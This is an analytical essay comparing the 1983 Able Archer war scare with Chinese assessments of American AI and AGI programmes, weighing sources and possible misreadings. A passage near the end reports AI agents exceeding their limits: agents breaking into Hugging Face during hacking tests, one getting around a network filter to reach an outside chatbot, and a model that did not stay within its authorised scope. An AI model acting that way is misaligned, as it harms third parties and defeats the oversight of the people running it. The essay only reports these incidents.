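1. The story of a near miss depends on Gordievsky. Miles describes a circle of authors who cite one another and, in the end, him. This is right about the telegram, but not about everything else. American signals intelligence and Soviet officers such as Viktor Yesin are independent evidence of the alert, and East German and Ukrainian papers are independent evidence of RYAN. Without Gordievsky, historians would lose the evidence that the KGB took this particular exercise for a possible attack, which is the part that a near miss most needs.

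2. RYAN was an unfinished research project and so could not have raised the alarm. Until early 1985 its papers usually called it a "problem" to be solved, and in 1983 Erich Mielke, the Stasi chief, was still complaining that the list of criteria was too narrow. The reply is that Soviet leaders did not need a finished system to be frightened. They also had military intelligence, and the General Staff was following the exercise with its own listening posts. The premise therefore defeats the claim that RYAN caused a panic, but says little about whether there was one.

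3. Memoirs and Politburo records are silent. Miles lists some twenty Russian memoirs and histories that treat the loss of the Korean airliner as the most dangerous moment of the period and do not mention Able Archer. The Politburo's meetings on 15 and 24 November dealt mainly with domestic matters, and on the 24th its members decided that Soviet forces should not shoot down the next stray foreign aircraft. The National Security Archive replies that Andropov was governing from his hospital bed, where Ogarkov remembered him as fully engaged in the defence of the country. Miles answers with Andropov's security detail, who recalled no emergency visits, and with the Politburo's special meeting on 2 September about the airliner.

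The minutes are weaker evidence than they look. On 23 November Soviet negotiators had walked out of the Geneva talks on missiles in Europe, one of the biggest foreign policy decisions of the year. Miles's summary of the next day's meeting does not mention it, which suggests that such decisions were made outside the formal sessions. The memoirs are harder to dismiss. Suppose five people who would have known of a panic later wrote frankly about the period, each with an even chance of mentioning it. If they chose independently, the chance that all five left it out is 1 in 32, so their silence would be strong evidence against a panic. If there was also an even chance that secrecy or embarrassment kept all five quiet, the figure rises to about 52 per cent (0.5 + 0.5 × 1/32), and their silence would be weak evidence. Andropov and Ustinov, the most likely to have discussed an attack, both died in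 1984.

4. Soviet officials who would have known deny it. Kornienko said twice that the exercise had never come to his attention, and Gorbachev, a Politburo member close to Andropov, said the same. The National Security Archive replies that the name "Able Archer" meant nothing to many officials, who knew only Autumn Forge. Kornienko could therefore have been truthful and still have handled the KGB paper that Tarasenko described. Gorbachev's main responsibilities in 1983 were agriculture and the economy. But the problem of the name does not explain all the denials. Anatolii Chernyaev, a senior party analyst, ruled out any "real fear of a nuclear attack", and Andrian Danilevich of the General Staff said that nobody had believed in an immediate threat. Vladlen Smirnoff, a naval intelligence officer, recognised the name and called Able Archer "just a typical exercise".

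5. The alert ended on 9 November, as the imaginary nuclear strikes began. The date is uncertain, especially for the aircraft. If it is right for the missile forces, it creates a further difficulty for Gordievsky, because commanders were relaxing at about the time the Centre was supposedly warning its officers of a countdown. The KGB and the General Staff may have been reading different evidence.

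6. The General Staff accepted Stanislav Petrov's judgement on 26 September that the reported American launch was false. Miles argues that officers who lived in constant fear of an attack would have challenged him. This is good evidence that they did not expect one that night. But Miles also remarks, in a footnote, that the incident shows how little confidence Soviet policymakers had in their own technology. If the officers dismissed the alarm because they distrusted a year-old satellite system, their reaction tells us less about what they thought of American intentions.

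Premises 3 to 5 together make it unlikely that the leadership as a whole expected an attack. They are weaker evidence against the idea that only a few men, or only the KGB, feared one.

### Kindling and match

The most useful outside reading of Miles is *Article Review 1024* (2021) by Joseph Torigian, a historian of Soviet and Chinese politics. Torigian accepts that Able Archer was not a crisis and praises Miles's article as nuclear history at its best. He takes it as a warning about using American archives to find out what foreign governments thought. He also asks whether, if Miles is right, leaders' calm in 1983 shows that nuclear peace is sturdy. He says that depends on how much "kindling" there was that autumn and how strong a "match" the exercise was.

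Miles's own evidence suggests that Able Archer was a weak trigger for a crisis. NATO held the exercise every year, and Warsaw Pact analysts knew much of the script and were used to watching it. The lack of a crisis under those conditions is a poor test of what would have happened after, say, a collision at sea or the shooting down of a second airliner. Torigian also notices that Miles's article stresses how tense the period was, while his book on the same years stresses that Reagan and Andropov both wanted better relations and kept talking behind the scenes. Torigian thinks the Petrov incident may be more revealing than Able Archer, because the Soviet warning system did report an attack.

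The uncertainty is greatest about the commanders below the Soviet leadership. In *Able Archer*, Fraise et al. (2023) reviewed the scholarship and found no good evidence that Moscow was about to launch a pre-emptive strike, but thought it too soon to say that the episode carried no risk. An accident or an American counter-alert could have frightened Soviet commanders in Poland and East Germany whatever Andropov believed, and some of them may have been physically able to use their weapons without permission.

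### Four claims

Much of the dispute comes from treating four separate claims as one. Miles mostly challenges the third and fourth, and the National Security Archive's best documents support the first and second.

| Claim | Evidence | What could change the grade |
|---|---|---|
| The KGB had orders to look for a surprise attack | Conclusive | Nothing likely |
| Senior officials feared war | Strong | Records showing which kind of war they feared |
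| Leaders thought an attack was imminent in November 1983 | Weak | The missing telegram, or the General Staff's assessments from that week |
| Leaders considered striking first that month | Very weak | Orders to nuclear units, or notes from Andropov's hospital room |

Nobody now disputes that the order was given. The texts of Andropov's speeches survive, and the East Germans recorded Kryuchkov discussing the work that followed from them.

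The evidence that Soviet officials feared war is strong because it comes from secret as well as public sources, and from people with different interests. It is strongest for fears of American superiority and of war through miscalculation. The evidence that they feared the United States might one day attack deliberately is moderate. It comes from Ustinov's speech to the Warsaw Pact ministers, Akhromeyev's recollection, the KGB paper that Tarasenko saw and Dobrynin's view of Andropov. These sources disagree about how likely an attack was and how soon it might come.

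The separate claim that Soviet leaders believed an attack was imminent in November rests mainly on the partial air alert and Gordievsky's telegram. The alert shows only that some commanders would not rule out an attack, which is also how Yesin remembered it. A leadership that expected missiles within days would probably have alerted more than selected units. The denials of Danilevich and Chernyaev also count against the claim. It still deserves a grade of weak rather than a lower one, because the KGB's assessments for that week remain closed and the two men whose opinions mattered most left no account.

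No published document or first-hand witness describes Soviet leaders discussing a first strike that month. The usual evidence is indirect: Soviet doctrine, the rehearsal of pre-emption in the Zapad 83 exercise, and the advisory board's judgement that some forces were preparing "to preempt or counterattack". The board could not tell which, and an aircraft armed for one was equally ready for the other.

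## 2017–2026: what Chinese analysts say about American AI programmes

Historians of the war scare can now compare what Soviet officials said in public with some of what they said in secret. China's internal assessments of American AI are closed, so the evidence consists of what Chinese writers and officials chose to publish, and it matters who they were. A ministry spokesman states the government's position. Officers and defence engineers who write for technical journals give professional opinions, often with research funding in mind. Analysts at state institutes advise the government and explain its views to foreigners. University scholars and company founders can usually speak more freely, but may know less about what the leaders think.

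### Military writers, 1988–2022

Military writers have produced the largest body of material. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a study in Lancaster University's repository, examines all 140 articles from 1988 to 2022 in China's largest academic database that have both "intelligent" (*zhineng*) and "military" (*junshi*) in the title. It combines a reading of the full texts, which total more than 800,000 Chinese characters, with software counts of the most common words and the words that appeared next to them. Most of the articles' writers worked for Chinese military institutes, universities or companies.

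Ninety of the 140 articles in the sample mention the United States, and its name appears more often than those of all other countries combined. The earliest article, by Qian Xiaojiang in 1988, described American computer systems that helped commanders make decisions and urged China to have "some sense of urgency". Hardly anyone followed it up until 2015. By then the Pentagon had announced its "Third Offset" strategy, a plan to keep the American military lead through new technology, including AI. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. The most cited article in the sample explains how AlphaGo worked and what an army might do with the same methods.

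One of its three authors, Hu Xiaofeng, taught at the National Defence University of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. In a separate article that year, he argued that an army without vehicles could buy them and one without computer networks could build them up gradually, but an army that fell behind in AI "may never catch up, because war may not give you time". War may not give an army time to catch up in tanks or radios either, so Hu's reason explains why a lag would be dangerous better than why it would be permanent. He also warned against being eager for quick success.

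Wang Li, of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, wrote in 2017 that the leading military powers, represented by the United States, were "striving to widen the gap with potential opponents". He concluded that China urgently needed to catch up. Wang's employer makes military electronics and would benefit if the government agreed. In 2021 three other writers called China's military AI "relatively lagging behind". Cai and Wei (2017) thought that China trailed even Israel and Russia in putting AI to practical use.

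Li Hao and Du Yanbo disagreed, arguing in *Military Digest* in 2022 that military reforms based on a vague idea of what AI could do would be useless or harmful, and might bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder". *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* reports that such caution is rare among the 140 articles, which overwhelmingly call for urgent action. It also acknowledges that people who write about military AI tend to be enthusiastic about it.

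The study concludes that Chinese strategists both feared American progress and copied it. Its best example is the Chinese government's national AI plan of July 2017, which came less than a year after two White House reports on AI and resembled them in many details. The plan aimed to build AI into the economy, society and national defence. The resemblance is good evidence of copying, though the study notes that some Chinese AI programmes were older than the American reports. Chinese interest in AI would probably have grown after 2015 anyway, because the technology was improving quickly. The Chinese writers mostly wanted to narrow the gap with the United States, whereas many Americans in those years worried that China was already winning.

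The sample has several weaknesses as evidence about AGI. It includes only articles with "military" in the title, so it would miss an article on the American race to AGI whose title left out that word. Word counts measure attention but cannot distinguish admiration from alarm, and the study gives no figure for how many writers thought Washington wanted permanent superiority. The conclusion names ChatGPT among the American successes that shocked Chinese strategists, but OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, a month before the sample ends. Nearly all of the articles were therefore written before American companies persuaded many politicians to take AGI seriously.

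### The Manhattan Project comparison

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to develop AGI. The original Manhattan Project was the secret American effort that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War, so the comparison could suggest to a foreign reader that the United States wanted a decisive weapon before anyone else had one. But Congress did not have to follow the commission's recommendation.

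The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025, was government policy but had a different purpose. It was to combine federal scientific data, national laboratory computers and automated experiments to speed up research on fusion, biotechnology, critical materials and semiconductors. The government also compared the mission to the Manhattan Project.

Li Yan responded two weeks later in *America's Genesis Mission* (2025). Li directs the institute for technology and cyber security at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a Beijing think tank that Western researchers have long linked to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. The article appeared on China-US Focus, a website that presents Chinese views to foreign readers, so it is both an expert's analysis and a message to Americans.

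Li described Genesis as a major effort by the United States to "solidify its dominance in AI". The order named no country, but Li thought its urgency was clearly a response to China, whose open models, such as DeepSeek and Qwen, had shown that a chip embargo was not enough.

But Li did not expect the effort to produce an advantage like the one the atomic bomb gave the United States in 1945. The Manhattan Project was secret and had one physical and engineering problem to solve, while AI improves through repeated small changes to data, algorithms and computing power. Researchers, money and ideas also cross borders, so Li thought no country could monopolise the technology any more. Nobody knows which line of research will succeed, so a central government platform may back the wrong ones. Li expected a "protracted war" rather than a sprint. Chinese readers would recognise the phrase from Mao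 Zedong's 1938 lectures on fighting Japan.

Li also listed practical obstacles. The Trump administration had cut federal research funding and had limited time left in office. The computers would need a lot of electricity from an ageing grid. Government agencies, universities and technology companies would have to share data and intellectual property, and might be reluctant to. Li concluded that the Manhattan Project label was "little more than a political rallying point".

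Most of this is sensible, but it suits a Chinese state institute to tell Americans that their restrictions have failed and that their new programme will struggle. Li is careless in at least one place, writing that Trump's order acknowledged that American science was lagging behind China's, which is hard to reconcile with Li's statement that the order names no country. The argument that no one can monopolise AI also depends on the technology continuing to spread. If the best American models stayed secret and began to speed up their own development, an American lead might last much longer than Li expects.

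Li does not mention AGI, and Genesis is a programme for using AI in science. The objection to a central crash programme applies more directly to the commission's 2024 proposal, which did have a single goal. But Li was not writing about that proposal, so the article is not a Chinese verdict on it.

### Doubts about AGI

Two outsiders, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, made the best-known claim about what Chinese advisers think of AGI. They argued in The Wire China in 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers were not convinced AGI was imminent. They said these advisers saw current AI methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. It was also unclear whether China's top leaders wanted AGI, since they had not made it a national priority.

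Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's evidence is mainly what the Chinese government was doing. It was encouraging firms to adopt AI, supplying them with computing power and data, supporting open models, and drafting rules for AI safety. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a large state investment in a Manhattan-style AGI project. This supports their view of Chinese priorities better than their claim about beliefs. A government might expect AGI soon and still concentrate on adoption because it thought adoption more useful, or it might keep its AGI work quiet.

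The essay does not name the advisers it describes. The two scholars also wanted Washington to cooperate with Beijing on AI risks, which was easier to argue for if China was not racing. Their claim is still plausible, because it fits the plans they describe and Li's remark that AI was in its infancy. But AI models improved a great deal during 2026, and some advisers may have changed their minds.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke thought that American companies used the idea of Chinese AGI to win cheaper energy, access to copyrighted data and lighter regulation. A Chinese analyst who agreed would be inclined to read much American talk of AGI as salesmanship, which is fairly reassuring. But American officials also acted on the idea. The same essay cites reports that President Biden's limits on chip exports were partly meant to secure an American lead in AGI, so a Chinese reader could reasonably think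 that the companies were exaggerating and the government believed them.

### Chip controls

Chinese ministries talk about American chip controls much more than about AGI. On 1 December 2026 the commerce ministry answered an American warning about the risks that Chinese laws posed to foreign investors. According to World Journal's *美政府示警投資風險 北京：惡意干涉中國內政* (2026), the ministry's spokesman called American limits on advanced semiconductors, and on Chinese companies' use of computing power abroad, an attempt to suppress China's AI. He also complained that sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups for alleged theft of trade secrets had no basis in fact. He described China's laws as defensive.

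This was a reply in a trade dispute, and AI was only one of many complaints. Even so, it doesn't take much suspicion to make the accusation. On 16 November the US Commerce Department had tightened the rules on advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Four days later Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The two governments largely agree that the controls are meant to keep the United States ahead, but they disagree about whether this is a legitimate security measure or an attempt to stop China developing.

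The foreign ministry uses more general language. In November its spokeswoman Mao Ning urged countries not to form exclusive groups or raise ideological barriers in AI, which she called a common asset of humanity, according to UA.News' *China urges against dividing countries into blocs in AI development*. She argued for wider access to the technology and did not say what the United States would do with AGI.

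University scholars sometimes describe the same conflict more broadly. Zhu Feng, dean of the School of International Studies at Nanjing University, told reporters that Trump's November meeting with the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, was their friendliest of the year but would not change the "fundamental choices" America had made to compete strategically with China (NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* (2026)). Zhu works at a state university, so his independence is limited, but he was less diplomatic than the official Chinese account, which called the talks "positive and constructive".

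### One dialogue with two names

On 24 September 2026 He Yadong, a spokesman for the Chinese commerce ministry, said that China and the United States had held a first dialogue on AI during their latest trade talks in the United States (Qin 2026, *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*). Trump and Xi then met in Washington and agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

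*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the official texts from both governments. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange to take place "by November 2026". China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with the next exchange to take place "in November 2026". The two passages are otherwise nearly the same in content.

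Trump had started to call all AI "super intelligence" because he thought "artificial" was a poor name for it. The White House said Xi had agreed to the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", as quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and the Chinese text continued to use "AI".

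The difference could cause confusion, because researchers use "superintelligence" to mean a machine far more capable than people in almost every field. Someone who read American documents literally could mistake a dialogue about ordinary AI for one about a programme that went beyond AGI. The foreign ministry evidently understood this, since it called the matter a question of phrasing, but a junior analyst searching American budgets for the term might be less sure that the difference was only one of phrasing.

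On 28 September Guo Jiakun, another foreign ministry spokesman, said that China was ready to keep talking to Washington through the dialogue. He presented it as part of building "strategic stability" and said that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI (Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026)). When a reporter asked on 8 October for the date of the first meeting, Mao Ning referred the reporter to the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*, which suggests that the foreign ministry was not in charge. udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, names Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, who lead the trade talks, as the chairs of the September dialogue.

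Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). He expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. Neither government's announcement defined an AI incident. Stephen Wu, an investor, asked whether the term covered a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher, wrote that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it would be unclear how one government could assure the other that it was not attacking. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes both men.

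Trump and Xi discussed AI again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where they were attending a summit of Pacific countries. Their governments described the result differently. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported Xi as saying that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The quoted remark does not specifically mention armed forces. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the military agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks, so it rests on Bessent's account.

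It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so Washington could perhaps count it as that exchange, but no report of the meeting calls it the dialogue's next round. Five days later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still listed that round as due in November. udn reported that both sides had confirmed it for the 27th, but did not name an official as the source. That is decent evidence that the two governments planned a meeting, but doesn't show that it took place.

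### Dominance, hype and disbelief

Six Chinese analysts make claims specific enough to compare. The table separates what they say about American aims or the American lead from any doubts they express about AI or the claims made for it.

| Voice | Standing | American aim or lead | Doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu Xiaofeng, 2016 | PLA university | A lead that China might never close | Warns against haste |
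| Wang Li, 2017 | State defence company | Trying to widen the gap | – |
| Li Hao and Du Yanbo, 2022 | Writers in *Military Digest* | – | Others overestimate AI's effect on war |
| Li Yan, 2025 | State-linked institute | Trying to secure dominance | The Manhattan Project label is political, and AI is in its infancy |
| Zhu Feng, 2026 | State university | Committed to strategic competition | – |
| Commerce ministry, 2026 | Government | Trying to suppress China's AI | – |

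Only Li Yan speaks of an American bid for dominance, though Wang and the commerce ministry make related accusations. Li Yan is also the only one who dismisses part of the American effort as political packaging. Li Hao and Du doubt that AI will change war as much as their colleagues expect, which is different from doubting AGI. None of these statements is about American AGI in particular. The claim that Chinese advisers doubt AGI is coming soon is based on Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke.

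Six sources are too few to show which view is most common. None comes from a company founder, which is a serious gap because the people who run Chinese AI laboratories have probably thought harder about AGI than ministry spokesmen have. The military writings are the oldest sources in the table, although the armed forces' worst-case assessments would matter most.

Li's article shows why the categories should stay separate. Li thought the United States wanted dominance and was also exaggerating, and expected it to fail. Li would therefore count as alarmed if the only question were whether Chinese experts believe America seeks dominance, but as calm if it were whether they take the Manhattan Project comparison seriously.

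### What public texts leave out

Foreigners who cannot read Chinese depend on translations, and translators naturally prefer striking texts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 Chinese articles on American AI sound alarmed. If translators choose half of those and one in 20 of the others, they produce 50 alarmed translations and 45 calm ones. An English reader would conclude that more than half of Chinese writers were alarmed, when the true share was 10 per cent. Translators who preferred reassuring texts would produce the opposite error.

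*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* avoids much of this problem because it uses every article that met its search rule, though its quotations are still a selection. It also cannot include what Chinese journals would not print, and officers who think their leaders have misjudged the United States have good reason not to say so in a publicly available magazine. Agreement among published articles is therefore weaker evidence that their authors agree than it would be in a country with a freer press.

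Each group also has reasons to slant what it publishes. Engineers who describe a dangerous gap may want funding. Ministries complain about chip controls because they want Washington to relax them, and Li may have written the article to make Americans doubt the value of their own programme. These motives do not make the statements false, but someone who had them might publish much the same thing whether or not he was afraid.

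None of the Chinese texts above describes an indicator programme like RYAN, either for an American attack or for a secret American AGI project. The closest is a 2020 article by a writer named Zhao, who recommended that China continue to track how foreign armed forces use AI and learn from their experience. Any large army does that, and Zhao wanted lessons for China's own forces, not signs of an attack. CICIR's reputed link to the Ministry of State Security shows at most that Chinese intelligence has access to people who follow American AI policy closely.

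Open Chinese sources do not mention a programme like RYAN, but Soviet officials did not write about RYAN in public either. Silence is about equally likely whether or not such a programme exists, so it is almost no evidence.

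## How far the Soviet case applies to Chinese fears of American AGI

Open sources cannot show whether China runs a search like RYAN, so the comparison is limited to whether Chinese analysts who looked for a secret American bid for AGI would face the problems that misled the KGB. Washington's reading of China is a good place to start, because Americans have argued about it in public and outsiders can check much of the evidence.

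### The American worst case

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) called for an AGI programme like the Manhattan Project, the first of 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress*. Under the proposal, Congress would let the government sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The Pentagon would give their equipment a "DX rating", the highest priority, which obliges suppliers to fill an order ahead of others. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI".

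*China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, published the same day in the newsletter Obsolete, objected that the commissioners had given no evidence for Helberg's claim. Their 793-page report mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. This is fair criticism of the published text, but the commissioners had also received classified briefings and put some of what they learned in a classified annex, so they may have had evidence they could not print. If so, hardly anyone in the public debate could check the claim. The article compared the episode to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more missiles than the United States, until new intelligence showed that it had four ICBMs.

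Six months later, *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025), a study for a Georgetown University research centre, provided better evidence for a Chinese AGI effort. It described two state-backed institutes in Wuhan. One, led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences, works on large models. The other, under Peking University, has built a "social simulator", a virtual society of software agents meant to help officials govern and to teach an AI how people behave. Its chief scientist, Zhu Songchun, thinks a machine must act in a real or simulated world before it can reach genuine AGI. In January 2025 China's main science-funding body included this kind of work in its guide for AGI research. Hannas and colleagues concluded that China and the United States are in a race to AGI, and that the Chinese government shares the goal.

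They do show that the Chinese state pays for AGI research. Whether it is racing depends partly on scale. The Wuhan centre that hosts the Academy's model had a capacity of 400 petaflops in September 2024. If the centre counts operations as Chinese AI centres usually do, that is roughly equivalent to 400 Nvidia H100 chips. The same month xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, announced a cluster of 100,000 H100s. Hannas and colleagues would answer that Wuhan is testing a route to AGI that needs less computing power. They may be right, but it is hard to call a modest investment in an unproven route a race.

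Some of the disagreement may come from translation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that the Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which sounds much less momentous than the English. The AI+ Initiative, China's plan for spreading AI through its economy, does not mention AGI. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the paper behind the Transformer article, had already made much the same argument in The Wire China, so the two articles are not independent evidence.

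Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) takes the middle position that Chinese developers are racing along "other axes of progress". Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow quoted by Transformer, lists these as efficiency, adoption and physical integration.

In 2026 official American attention moved from AGI towards dependence on Chinese technology. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a research paper from March, describes cheap open models and Chinese manufacturing as reinforcing each other. USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has a chapter on China's "bid to control" AI technology from chips to models. In a joint report that November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) called the distribution of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, "a deliberate PRC strategy to expand global dependence".

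That may well be true, and the committee points to state policy and capital behind the effort. But closed models would hardly have reassured Congress, because an analyst could have taken the secrecy as a sign of a hidden project. The Stasi's list likewise asked for reports of both more and less activity at Western intelligence stations.

### One inference, two countries

The next table applies the same suspicious reasoning to both countries. The readings and the row on travel are invented, but the facts in the other rows have published sources. The Washington Times (2025) described a study by Strider, an intelligence company, and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank. The study gave the addresses of China's 207 AI data centres and reported that firms behind an underwater centre off Hainan had military ties. Transformer is the source for the American contracts and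 the White House adviser's remark.

| Sign | Worst-case American reading of China | Worst-case Chinese reading of the United States | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Laboratories are hiding their best models | Laboratories are saving their best models for the Pentagon | Companies protect trade secrets and worry about misuse |
| Data-centre growth | 207 centres are more than industry needs | Hundreds of billions of dollars are more than customers need | Companies expect demand to grow |
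| Military contracts | The firms behind the Hainan centre serve the army | Palantir and Scale AI serve the Pentagon | Armed forces buy useful software |
| Public denials | Planners left AGI out of AI+ to hide the goal | Sriram Krishnan called imminent AGI "a distraction" to lull Beijing | Officials mean what they say |
| Limits on staff travel | Beijing is protecting a secret project | Washington is protecting a secret project | Employers fear spying and poaching |

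Denials provide almost no evidence, because a government would issue them whether or not it had a secret project. Reassurance can even make matters worse. Gertz, in *China speeding up U.S. subversion, global expansion, report warns(Ⅱ)*, quotes the USCC's chairman, Randall Schriver, who took Beijing's phrase "constructive strategic stability" to mean restraining the United States while China pursued its own aims.

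Analysts can check an inference by asking whether they would accept it about their own country. An American who regards Palantir's contracts as ordinary procurement has no good reason to treat a Chinese supplier's contracts as proof of a secret AGI project. This tests only the reasoning, since one country may be racing even if the other is not. A worried Chinese analyst has better documentary evidence than a worried American one. As Obsolete points out, only the United States has an official commission publicly urging a militarised race to AGI. But the Chinese state publishes much less of the advice it receives, so censorship may explain part of the difference.

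### A hypothetical watch list

A Chinese ministry that wanted early warning of a secret American AGI project might watch for the four signs below, which are invented examples.

| Sign | Alarming reading | Innocent explanation | What would separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company withholds a finished model | The government is using it secretly | The model is unsafe or too expensive to run | Outside testers confirm the fault, and the company later releases a repaired version |
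| A training run stops | The work has moved to a secret site | An accident, a security repair or faulty equipment | Outsiders confirm the cause, and the work resumes in the same place |
| Laboratories and the government grow closer | The state is taking over | Purchases, safety testing or lobbying | The government takes custody of the models, issues a DX rating, or stops researchers publishing |
| Power use rises | A huge secret training run | More customers | Revenue and usage rise in step with power |

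Power use is the easiest of the four signs to watch, since satellites can photograph substations and cooling equipment, but it is probably the least informative. American companies would be using more electricity with or without a secret project. The signs of a government takeover are much more informative because they are rare in normal times. In that respect they are more like a NATO commander's request to use nuclear weapons, which the KGB rightly listed, than a full car park at the White House. A very popular AI product could also produce several signs at once, by raising power use, attracting government buyers and making the company more secretive about its next model.

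Events at OpenAI in August and September 2026 matched the first two rows. In July some of the company's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing them on hacking tasks. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had then paused, for two weeks, some of the training that prepared its latest models for release. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in another training run got around a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use involving tools for its most capable models. Reuters then relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In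 internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

A Chinese analyst who assumed the worst could connect these events. American AI agents had cooperated to attack a real company. OpenAI had just rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" on its scale for hacking ability and had given only a few testers the full version. When its successor was then shelved, the analyst might conclude that the American government had taken it. He would also notice that the Associated Press connected the September pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites.

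The innocent account fits the evidence better. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, published an independent investigation in August. A company inventing a cover story would be unlikely to let its victim disclose the incident first, and the pauses delayed OpenAI while its American rivals kept working. The evidence about GPT-6.1 is weaker because the tests were internal. Confirmation from an outside tester would help, as would the later release of a repaired model.

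But even if a company honestly explained that it was withholding a model for good reasons, a Chinese analyst would still have something to worry about. NATO gained only practice from Able Archer, whereas the company would still have the model, and its government could ask to use it.

### Where the comparison holds

Both cases involve ambiguous signs and boasts like the American admiral's about Kamchatka. The White House's AI Action Plan of 2025 begins with the claim that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. At a conference in Shanghai that summer, a Chinese participant complained that this line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. Transformer reported the complaint, citing Samm Sacks, an American researcher who was there.

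Company leaders have gone further than officials. In a public 2024 essay, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, described a strategy in which allied democracies would build AI quickly and restrict their rivals' access to chips. Authoritarian countries could then move towards democracy and share the economic benefits, or face a superior military equipped with AI. This strategy comes close to the defeat without fighting that Andropov feared in 1981.

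People in both countries also stand to gain from raising alarm. In 2017 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Lobbyists have used the race with China to oppose a Californian safety bill and, according to Lawfare, to support a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Sacks said of Washington. The Chinese defence engineers who wrote about a widening gap had similar reasons to emphasise it.

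Official claims are easier to challenge in the United States than they were in the Soviet Union. Obsolete could attack the USCC on the day its report came out, but no KGB officer could do that to Andropov. Gertz's *China speeding up U.S. subversion, global expansion, report warns(Ⅰ)* reports the USCC's view that Xi's military purges have concentrated decisions about war in fewer hands than at any time since Mao. If that is right, Chinese officers now have less reason to tell their superiors that a threat is exaggerated. The USCC is hawkish on China, but here that is a reason to take the risk of Chinese misreading seriously.

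### Where it breaks down

The largest difference is the time available to react. A Pershing II would have given Moscow perhaps ten minutes, whereas an advantage in AI would build up over months or years. A Chinese analyst who saw an alarming sign could wait for another, or his government could ask Washington about it. This difference matters less to anyone who expects a "fast takeoff", in which AI that does AI research improves so quickly that a small lead becomes permanent. According to Transformer, that idea became popular in American policy circles after ChatGPT appeared. If Chinese leaders came to share it, they would probably feel that time was short even if it was not.

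American AI laboratories also publish far more than NATO's nuclear planners did, including test results, prices and reports of their own accidents. This openness protects against the worst errors, but it does not guarantee good estimates. Before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, it told American officials that it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. Five months later the Chinese company DeepSeek, which was fairly open about its work, matched the breakthrough. The Washington Times attributes this account to Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI, who said the government was surprised too.

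Finally, RYAN's officers looked for signs of an order to attack. AGI would not begin with such an order, and people disagree about what it is. The USCC defined it as AI "as good as or better than" human abilities and, in the same sentence, as AI that would surpass the sharpest minds at every task. Critics of the race metaphor in Lawfare make a related point, that AI competition has no finish line. Chinese spies therefore could not raise a false alarm about an intercepted order, but they also could not reassure anyone by reporting that no order had been given, which was the only reassurance RYAN's officers could offer in its last years.

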